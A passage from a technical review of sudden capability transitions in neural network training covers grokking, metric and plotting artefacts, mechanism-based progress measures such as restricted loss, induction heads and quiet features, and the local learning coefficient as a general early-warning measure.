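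Held-out accuracy climbs later than training accuracy because the training examples cover some directions in the space of inputs poorly. The student's errors along those directions barely affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they count in full on new examples. Let $\lambda$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and suppose it is below 1. Late in training, both losses fall at about the same exponential rate, and the held-out loss is higher by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. It reaches the tolerance later, and for a very small tolerance the delay is

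$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With four training examples per weight ($\lambda = 0.25$) and a learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 140 steps. With only 1.2 examples per weight ($\lambda = 0.81$), it is about 11,500 steps. The student does nothing new during that time.

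Levi and colleagues found similar behaviour in two-layer networks, including some nonlinear ones. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) independently reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. A late rise in held-out accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has switched from memorising to understanding.

But this explanation doesn't cover the best-known cases. In the linear model with $\lambda$ below 1, the held-out loss falls throughout training. In modular arithmetic, however, Barez and colleagues describe a held-out loss that stays high for a long time and then drops sharply, and a threshold on accuracy cannot cause a sharp drop in loss. Other solvable models also suggest that the change itself can be abrupt. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) cites one that treats grokking as a first-order phase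 transition, an abrupt change like water freezing.

### The step axis

A logarithmic step axis, like the one Chang and colleagues used, gives every tenfold increase in steps the same width. Suppose a skill improves at a constant rate, from 0% at the start to 100% at step 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis that begins at step 10, the curve reaches only 10% after four fifths of the width and climbs the rest of the way in the last fifth, so steady progress looks like a late jump.

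This affects the original grokking result. In the network that Power and colleagues trained, generalisation came almost entirely between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. The climb may therefore have taken most of the run, in which case it would not count as a transition in the sense used here. Either axis shows a long delay before the climb.

A linear axis has the opposite fault of compressing early changes. In a run of a trillion tokens, the window in which induction heads formed (2.5 to 5 billion) would take up 0.25% of a linear axis, and almost any change that early would look sudden. The same window takes up a tenth of a logarithmic axis from one billion to one trillion.

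### Jumps without a threshold

Scoring rules don't explain every jump, because some jumps remain under continuous scores. The most direct evidence is the per-token loss curves from the previous section, since the loss on a token has no threshold.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested benchmarks in the same way. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and plotted each checkpoint's score against its training loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, all three models stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. A Chinese exam and two sets of math word problems had about the same threshold. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability of the correct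 answer or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

This is good evidence that a real improvement can begin at a definite point, but weaker evidence that the improvement is sudden, because the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. They were plotted against loss rather than training steps. Loss usually falls more slowly as training continues, so the climb would look even more gradual against steps. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart, too far apart to show a change that took less training than that.

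*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This score is continuous but just as strict, because one badly predicted token is enough to make it bad. If the score is below 0.69 nats, every token has a probability above one half, and exact match would give 1. Models that differed only in their random seed learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. Their scores still fell into separate clusters, so the cutoff in exact match was not the only cause of the division. This doesn't show how fast any one run changed, though, because the clusters compare different runs.

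*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training, and presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation. Word length and vocabulary are likely to move together anyway, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

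Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden changes but not all. They say it does not explain sharp changes in internal representations, and they leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Smooth scores that hide a change

A continuous score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Suppose a model has to answer a sum with a single digit. At first it spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8 nats. Once it has learned that the answer is a digit, but not which one, the loss falls to 2.3 nats. Nearly four fifths of the possible improvement has happened before the model can do any arithmetic. If it then learns to add within a few hundred steps, the jump in accuracy describes that change better than the loss does, and someone who relied on the loss might dismiss the jump.

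The same doubt applies to a check in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved with model size even when accuracy was close to random. The improvement could reflect hidden progress on the task or progress on something easier. The paper still classes the abilities as emergent and says the check gives no straightforward way to predict them.

Du and colleagues ran into this problem with the Brier score (lower is better), which was already falling before their models could answer any questions. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random averages 1.5, and one that spreads it evenly gets 0.75. Learning to spread probability evenly therefore halves the score without any knowledge of the subject. Du and colleagues avoided the mistake by comparing their results with 0.75, the best possible score for a model that ignores the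 question.

Summary statistics can also hide jumps. To search BIG-Bench for emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total range of performance by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the cutoff despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The survey also finds that performance remains discontinuous on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

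Averaging over easy and hard questions can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how scores on the easy part of a benchmark can fall while those on the hard part rise. If the score on the easy half falls from 60% to 40% and the score on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%, the average stays at 35%. When the easy score stops falling, the average starts to rise, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

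A change of mechanism may also leave a score untouched, just as it can leave the loss on a single token untouched.

### Telling the cases apart

The easiest test is to compute a continuous score from the same checkpoints and questions as the thresholded one. If both jump, the threshold can't be the whole explanation. If only the thresholded score jumps, the threshold probably made the change look sudden, but the network may still have changed its method. The continuous score needs a baseline, such as the 0.75 in Du's experiment, to separate the skill from formatting and hedging. A larger test also helps, because it can reveal progress that an ordinary test records as zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how an evaluation with fine enough resolution can make success on individual problems predictable from small models.

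Plotting the same data on linear and logarithmic step axes takes almost no effort and reveals jumps that depend on the axis, but it doesn't establish how short a change must be to count as sudden. The number of steps between, say, 10% and 90% of the total improvement is more informative than either plot. Neither the plots nor the step count helps if the change happened between two checkpoints.

Repeating the run with other seeds guards against chance. BIG-Bench alone has close to 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some would appear to jump by chance. The same problem arises when someone watches hundreds of metrics during a run. A jump that recurs at a similar step in several runs is unlikely to be noise, but it may still come from the metric, since exact match distorts every run in the same way. A jump that doesn't recur may still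 be real, because some runs may never learn the skill. Each run should be plotted as a separate curve, because the average of five runs that jump at different times rises gradually.

Identifying the cause requires intervening on the supposed mechanism during training, which none of these tests does. Disabling an attention head after training shows only that the finished model relies on it. Barez and colleagues describe a stronger experiment by Olsson and colleagues. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to pass on information about the previous token. When Olsson and colleagues built this step into the architecture, one-layer models learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, suppressing the attention heads that track syntax delayed the grammatical ability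 that normally follows them.

If changing the mechanism moves the transition, the two did not coincide by chance. But an intervention can also slow or speed up learning in general, so it needs a control, such as a similar change to an unrelated part of the network. It also can't show that the mechanism formed suddenly, since gradual changes in many attention heads can add up to an abrupt change in behaviour. And it requires a hypothesis about the mechanism and further training, either from the start or by continuing from one checkpoint in two versions that differ in one respect. That is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

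## Metrics built from a known mechanism

Researchers who doubt the shape of a curve can use progress measures to look inside the network. They usually identify the mechanism in the finished network first, then use it to build a measure they can apply to earlier checkpoints. The idea comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which derived its measure from theory. Nanda and colleagues added the step of dissecting a trained network.

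A metric built from a known mechanism should move before the transition, have a causal link to it, and vary more smoothly than the behaviour does. Each of these properties needs its own evidence, and most metrics have good evidence for only one or two.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is the puzzle from which Michaud and colleagues built their 500 tasks: telling whether $k$ particular bits of a random $n$-bit string contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find out which $k$ bits matter. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, and $S$ is the set of relevant positions, the answer is a product:

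$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Knowing only part of $S$ does not improve accuracy. If three bits matter and a learner multiplies only two of them, or two of them and a wrong one, it gets exactly half its answers right, which is no better than random guessing. Accuracy therefore cannot show that the learner is close to finding $S$.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. Every kind could solve the puzzle within 100,000 steps, though sometimes in only a fifth of the random trials. In almost all of them, the error showed no visible progress for a long time and then fell quickly. (In two kinds the plateau was missing, and the error fell steadily from the start.)

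The timing of the drop is inconsistent with blind search, although such a curve looks like a blind search that eventually succeeds by chance. A blind search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other single try, yet none of a million trials finished much sooner than usual. When Barak and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples, the drop came at about the same time, so the initial weights had largely determined when it would happen.

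The explanation lies in the gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights. Take a neuron that is either on or off for a given input. While the network's output is still close to zero, the average push on the weight of bit $i$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,\big]$$

where $\sigma'(w \cdot x)$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Because $x_i^2 = 1$, multiplying $y$ by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Multiplying $y$ by an irrelevant bit gives a product of $k+1$ bits. Whether a neuron is on correlates more strongly with products of few bits than with products of many, so the relevant weights get a stronger push. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

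The gap is easy to compute for a neuron with 31 inputs whose starting weights are all +1 or −1. If four bits matter, the correlation is about 0.0025 for a relevant bit and 0.0003 for an irrelevant one, a ratio of nine to one. In a batch of 128 examples, the noise is about 25 times larger than even the stronger correlation. But the noise averages out over thousands of steps, while the correlation keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

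The loss doesn't show this growth because the output depends on all the relevant weights at once. One of the architectures, which Barak and colleagues call a PolyNet, multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the input together. Suppose $k$ is 3 and each sum is coming to depend on a different relevant bit. When the weights on those three bits have reached a tenth of their final size, the correct product appears in the output at a thousandth of its final strength. The weights may have grown tenfold by then without affecting the error. For an idealised version of this network, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training before convergence.

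A metric computed directly from the weights does show the growth. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* reports that the metric Barak and colleagues proposed, which measures how similar the weights are to those of a network that solves the puzzle, improves throughout training, even while test performance is flat. In this case, theory explains why the metric moves and the loss does not. But the metric can be computed only if the solution is already known, and then there is no need to train a network to find which bits matter.

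### Modular addition

The best-known progress measures come from studies of grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, like hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it for 40,000 steps on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of these training pairs at every step. The model fitted the training pairs early, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. The same happened with all five random seeds they show.

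#### The learned algorithm

The network adds numbers by adding angles. It turns each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round a circle $k$ times. Let $\theta$ be the angle for $a$ and $\phi$ the angle for $b$. The network gets the cosine and sine of their sum from the usual trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

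$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

The last layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With any single frequency $k$, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores 0.998, so one frequency barely separates them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Because different wrong answers score high at different frequencies, adding the five terms with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6.

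The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum improves the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing the five key frequencies lowers the network's performance to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies improves it slightly.

#### Restricted and excluded loss

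Knowing the algorithm makes it possible to divide the output at any checkpoint into the part that comes from the algorithm and everything else. Let $z_t$ be the output scores at step $t$, let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the waves at the key frequencies, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average loss. Then

$$\text{restricted loss} = \mathcal{L}(\Pi z_t), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = \mathcal{L}(z_t - \Pi z_t)$$

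Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if it used only the trigonometric algorithm. On unseen pairs, it falls once the algorithm starts to give right answers, even if the rest of the network still makes the final output wrong. Excluded loss is the loss the network would have without the algorithm. On training pairs, it stays low as long as memorised answers are enough, and rises when the network starts relying on the algorithm instead.

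Nanda and colleagues use the two measures to divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation.** The network stores the answers to the training pairs. Training loss falls, and excluded loss falls with it because the stored answers don't depend on the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation.** The waves at the key frequencies grow, and restricted loss falls. Accuracy on unseen pairs remains low, because the memorising part of the network still adds misleading scores to them.
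- **Cleanup.** Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removes the memorising part. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during this phase, after the algorithm is already in place.

The jump at around step 10,000 therefore reflects the removal of an obstacle more than the learning of a new skill. Two other findings support this account. First, grokking did not occur in this task without regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights, here from weight decay). Second, Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the generalising one, and used this explanation to predict two new effects that they then observed.

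Restricted loss still cannot serve as a warning signal for the next run, because a network with different initial weights may settle on frequencies other than 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The task does not favor these five, since multiplying every number by a constant modulo 113 can turn any frequency into any other while leaving the task the same. An observer would have to follow all 56 distinct frequencies and see which ones stood out. That is feasible here only because Nanda and colleagues had already shown that frequencies are what to follow.

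### The same measures on a different task

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether such measures give early warning on another task where networks grok. Their network decides whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). It trained on only 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

Here the rule is a checkerboard. If the outputs for all pairs are laid out in a 48 × 48 grid, the correct pattern alternates between positive and negative, so its value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

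$$R_{ij} = \frac{(-1)^i(-1)^j}{48}$$

Lin and Wang measured how much of this checkerboard pattern was in the network's output at each checkpoint. They computed restricted loss on unseen pairs, keeping only the checkerboard and the average output, and excluded loss on the training pairs, with the checkerboard removed. Adapting the approach of Barak and colleagues, they also recorded how far the weights had moved from their starting values and how much of the activity in the last hidden layer followed the checkerboard.

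They computed all of these metrics in four runs, and hardly any gave early warning. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 steps before the ordinary test loss. In one run, the network had fitted its training pairs by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 9,600, so 50 steps was roughly half a percent of the time between the two. Excluded loss kept falling and turned upward only around the time of generalisation. The weights changed most early in training and then levelled off, and the checkerboard appeared in the hidden layer only as the test loss fell.

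The comparison covers only four runs, which Lin and Wang selected for a long plateau and a sharp rise. Of the 1,000 runs they screened, only 105 met their criteria. The comparison is still fair, because the measures were exact for this task and the runs were clear cases of grokking. It shows that restricted loss can accurately track the mechanism and still give almost no lead time. The long lead in modular addition was specific to that task, where the mechanism grew slowly while the model still relied on a memorised solution.

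Lin and Wang detected an earlier change in these runs, however, by briefly raising or lowering the weight decay at different points of the plateau and recording how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent relation to the effect. From roughly step 5,000 in their example run, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern appeared about 4,000 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The method can't serve as an alarm in this form, because measuring the effect of an adjustment requires training the altered copy until it generalises. Lin and Wang trained 3,310 copies for that one run.

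### Features that form before the loss falls

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* starts from textbook algorithms rather than a reverse-engineered network. The study trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, choosing the most activities that don't overlap, and five problems on graphs (networks of points joined by lines). No network saw the same example twice, so memorisation can't explain the results the way it does in grokking. In six of the tasks, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation barely improved over a wide range of computation, then dropped abruptly. The loss also dropped abruptly within single training runs.

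A standard algorithm for each task computes intermediate values on the way to the answer. When adding numbers, one of these values is the carry. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, it is the queue of points still to be visited. The paper tested whether the network's activations contained such values with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. There was one probe for each layer and each position in the text, trained on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen. A probe can read some information off any network that receives the input, so the baseline was the same probes trained on networks with random weights.

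The carries, the queue and some other values, which the paper calls quiet features, became readable before the loss on the task began to fall. Loud features, such as the largest sum ending at the current number in the list, appeared only during or after the drop. Early positions came first for addition and multiplication, but late positions came first for breadth-first search. Features also didn't always appear in the order in which the algorithm needs them, so the textbook algorithm doesn't reliably predict what a network will learn first.

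Addition shows why a quiet feature can leave the loss unchanged. Each bit of the answer is the parity of the two input bits in that column and the carry. As in sparse parity, knowing only two of these three bits doesn't help predict the result. A network that computes the carry but can't yet combine it with both input bits still predicts the answer bit no better than chance.

To find out whether the networks used these features, the authors removed them. If a probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the activations $x$, the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided is

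$$x^* = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They put $x^*$ in place of $x$ at every position and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, relative to a random direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
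| Addition, 16 bits | Bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

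The results for the carry are consistent and large. Those for the first number's bits are erratic, though any method of adding has to use those bits. The most likely reason is that a probe finds one direction in which the information is readable, while the network may be reading it from another. So the network doesn't always use a feature in the form a probe can read, and removing that direction without harm doesn't prove that the information is unnecessary. The removals also show what the trained network depends on, but not that the early appearance of a carry caused the later drop in loss.

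Among networks of the same size, the probes' error on some of the quiet features fell with longer training, then rose past the transition. An earlier version of the paper describes many of these features as disappearing, but the published version notes that the error stayed below the random baseline and suggests that the networks may have switched to a different representation. If so, an alarm triggered by a high probe score could miss a network already past the transition, and a falling score wouldn't mean that the network had lost the ability.

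### Induction heads

The induction head is the mechanism that researchers have followed most closely in language models. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and, later, A B. In an early layer, an attention head called a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". In a later layer, the induction head uses that record to attend from the second B to C, and raises the probability that C comes next. The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the output of the first.

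Olsson and colleagues tracked this circuit through both the model's behavior and its internals. To measure behavior, they used the in-context learning score, the gap already mentioned between the losses on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. The score doesn't depend on any theory of how the model uses context, so anyone studying in-context learning could have computed it before induction heads were known.

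The prefix-matching score is measured inside the model, and it requires knowing what to look for. The model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. The tokens are random so that knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict them. A head with a score near 1 does almost nothing except look up what came next last time. The original definition of an induction head was looser than this score implies. Olsson and colleagues admit that they had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads after it.

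The two scores changed in the same window, as did the training loss, which showed a small bump. The internal score was therefore an excellent detector and explained the bump, but it gave no early warning of the change in the other score. An early warning would have to come from an earlier part of the circuit. The obvious candidate is the previous-token head, whose use in forecasting comes up later.

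The best evidence that the circuit causes the ability is the experiment, described earlier, in which Olsson and colleagues used a "smeared key" to build the previous-token step into the architecture. A head computes where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Smearing mixes each key with the key of the position before it, so the keys contain the record "preceded by B" from the start of training.

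Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, extended the theory using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that movement along only three of those dimensions accounts for the appearance of the induction head. For long contexts, the time until it appears grows roughly with the square of the context length. The theory can therefore predict the timing without data from the run, though the formula shouldn't be expected to apply unchanged to a full language model.

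#### A circuit with several parts

Induction can also be one part of a larger mechanism, where several measures can show which part is missing. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = ?", with all sums modulo 59. The network uses a modified induction head to look up what each letter stands for, then adds the numbers using the same kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues found. Exoo and colleagues wrote seven progress measures for the parts of this circuit.

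In the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers. Towards the end of that period, a probe could predict with 80% accuracy which letter a number had been assigned to, but the network had not yet learned to use the assignment. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the final position began to attend to the letters in the sum as well as the numbers, the lookup in the second layer sharpened, and accuracy on problems with letters rose sharply.

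A second jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, had a much narrower cause. The training data never put the letter b in second place in a sum, and until this jump the network could not look it up there. In a repeat run with different initial weights, the late difficulty was with the letter k in first place. A metric written for the b problem would have shown nothing in the second run, but the broader measures of whether attention reached the right numbers would have applied in both.

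### Syntax and factual recall

A masked language model learns by filling in words that have been blanked out of a text, using the words on both sides. *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the formula for dating a break, studied how such a model acquires grammar. Its internal metric tracks syntactic attention structure, a pattern in which attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Chen and colleagues report that this structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, and that accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. Suppressing the structure delayed that improvement.

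This is a real precursor, supported by an intervention. But the structure formed during a visible drop in the loss, so anyone watching the ordinary loss curve would have known just as early that something was happening. Someone watching the tailored metric would also have known that the change concerned syntax, and so which test to run next.

Barez and colleagues describe another case, from Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in which the internal metric has a larger advantage. The attention circuits that recall facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued, and performance improved rapidly afterwards. Together with the quiet features, this is evidence that the gap between mechanism and behaviour isn't limited to grokking.

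### An abrupt total from gradual parts

*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh and colleagues (2024), presents evidence that behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change in any single component. In its controlled setting, as Barez and colleagues summarise it, many attention heads gradually came to behave like induction heads. Their contributions were largely additive, and the sharp transition came from their combined effect.

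A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that a model chooses among 1,000 labels, and that eight heads each raise the score of the right one at a constant rate, from 0 to 2 over some period. The right label's lead then grows steadily from 0 to 16. Because the model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, the probability of the right label is only 11% when 30% of the period has passed, but 94% when 60% has. No head did anything special in between. (The loss on the label falls more evenly, from 6.9 nats at the start to 2.2 and then 0.07, so the choice of metric matters here too.)

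In such a network, a search for the one head that changed at the moment of the jump would fail even if the jump was real. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that a component-level analysis can find only gradual change "without being wrong". Gradual change in the parts makes advance notice possible, but the observer has to know which heads to add up and how large a total the behaviour requires, and neither is obvious until one run has finished.

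### What has to be known beforehand

Nearly all of these measures are limited because researchers defined them after they knew the mechanism. Barez and colleagues say the same of nearly all the evidence for internal early warning. Researchers looking back at a jump can choose, from many possible numbers, one that happened to rise before it. They also never see a run in which that number rises and no jump follows.

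How much the limit matters depends on what the metric's definition refers to. Restricted loss, as first defined, refers to five frequencies found in one network, so each new run needs a new analysis. The prefix-matching score refers only to where a head attends, so once Olsson and colleagues had worked out what induction heads do, anyone could compute it at any step during training, in any transformer with attention heads. Quiet features are in between. The carry is defined by arithmetic, not by a particular network, so a probe for it could be ready before training starts, but the removals were needed to find out which of the readable values the network relied on.

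Even a measure prepared in advance may not transfer to a larger model. Grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over. Transfer may also be unreliable between small tasks, since the same kind of measure that tracked a long build-up on one task gave 50 steps of notice in Lin and Wang's work.

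When no model has yet acquired a capability, researchers have no finished mechanism to analyze. They have to base a tailored internal metric on a theory of how training will proceed, an algorithm the network might plausibly use, or a related mechanism in an existing model. Each option involves guessing how the new capability will work, and if the guess is wrong, the metric can stay flat while the model acquires the capability.

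## General measures that need no knowledge of the task

General measures don't require a correct guess about the mechanism a network learns, because the same formula applies to a network that adds numbers and to one that predicts English text. If these measures respond to the changes that tailored metrics reveal, someone monitoring a training run could use them to notice a change that nobody had thought to test for.

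### The local learning coefficient

In the space of possible weights, many points close to a checkpoint have almost the same loss, because some changes to the weights hardly affect the output. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast this low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. Let $w^*$ be a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For small $\epsilon$,

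$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. In simple cases $m$ is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

If a single weight $w$ has its best value at 0 and the loss rises as $w^2$, making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the permitted range of $w$ 10 times narrower, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the range becomes only about 3 times narrower, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. If $w$ has no effect on the loss, the range stays the same and $\lambda$ is 0. When each weight affects the loss separately, these contributions add up. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights the network effectively uses, which is why researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

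The local learning coefficient (LLC) does not depend on how steep the loss is, so it is 1/2 for both $w^2$ and $100w^2$. Measures based on the Hessian's largest values mainly track steepness, so they can miss changes that the LLC detects.

The reason to expect the LLC to change at a transition comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ training examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

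$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

with $\ell_n(w^*)$ the average loss at the best point in the region. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but an LLC higher by 5. The simple solution wins until $0.01\,n$ exceeds $5 \ln n$, which happens at about 4,200 examples, and then the preference switches to the complex one. Loss and LLC change together at the switch.

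Ordinary training follows one path through the weights instead of comparing whole regions, as Bayesian inference does, so Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian theory as an analogy. They cite experiments on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) in which both training and Bayesian inference went through rapid transitions and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) changed suddenly.

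### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the checkpoint's weights, the software takes a short random walk. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the starting point. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\,\Big]$$

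where $\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]$ is the average loss during the walk and $n\beta$ controls how strongly the loss restrains it. If the loss rises as $w^2$ along some direction, the noise raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives back 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the result is 1/4, as it should be.

For a language model with 3 million parameters, the full procedure used 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint and took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU) for the whole run. Repeat runs with fewer walks took about 2 hours each on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Computing time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the full procedure would take about 200,000 GPU hours for a model with 3 billion parameters and the same number of checkpoints.

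The walk's settings need tuning. If the steps are too small, the estimate doesn't settle, and if the loss is weighted too heavily, the estimate diverges. If the pull back to the start is too weak, the walk drifts to a place with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues checked their settings at both. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and weights in the middle of training are usually not at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and it is not yet known why.

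### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two models. One is a two-layer language model that consists only of attention heads, like some of the models in which Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads. The other, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression in context. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs related by a linear rule, with some noise, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

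They smoothed each LLC curve and used its plateaus, where the slope was close to zero, as boundaries between stages. Then they searched each stage for changes with metrics written for the two tasks.

| Stage | Training steps | Change found | End of stage clear in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | No |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position; learns common three- and four-token phrases | No |
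| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form | No |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; the model learns from context | No |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None found | – |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples | Yes |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Infers the rule from the examples | Yes |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero | No |
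| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues and spreads to earlier layers | No |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found | – |

The loss curve clearly showed only two of the eight boundaries between stages. Statistics based on the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. The first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared with all five seeds. In three of the language-model runs, the last stage split further, but the estimates were noisy by then.

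LR3 and LR4 are the best evidence for using a general measure. The regression model kept improving on typical sequences while it got worse at learning from unusual ones, and the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the fall came from the zeroed weights, which left the output insensitive to many parameters. A developer watching the average loss would have seen only improvement and had no particular reason to test large inputs.

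The evidence that these are sudden changes is much weaker. LR4 takes 194,000 of the run's 500,000 steps, which is far too long for a transition in the sense used here. The plateaus also depend on the gaps between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the cutoff for "close to zero" and the use of a logarithmic step axis. The software finds the boundaries automatically once those choices are fixed, but other choices could divide the same run differently.

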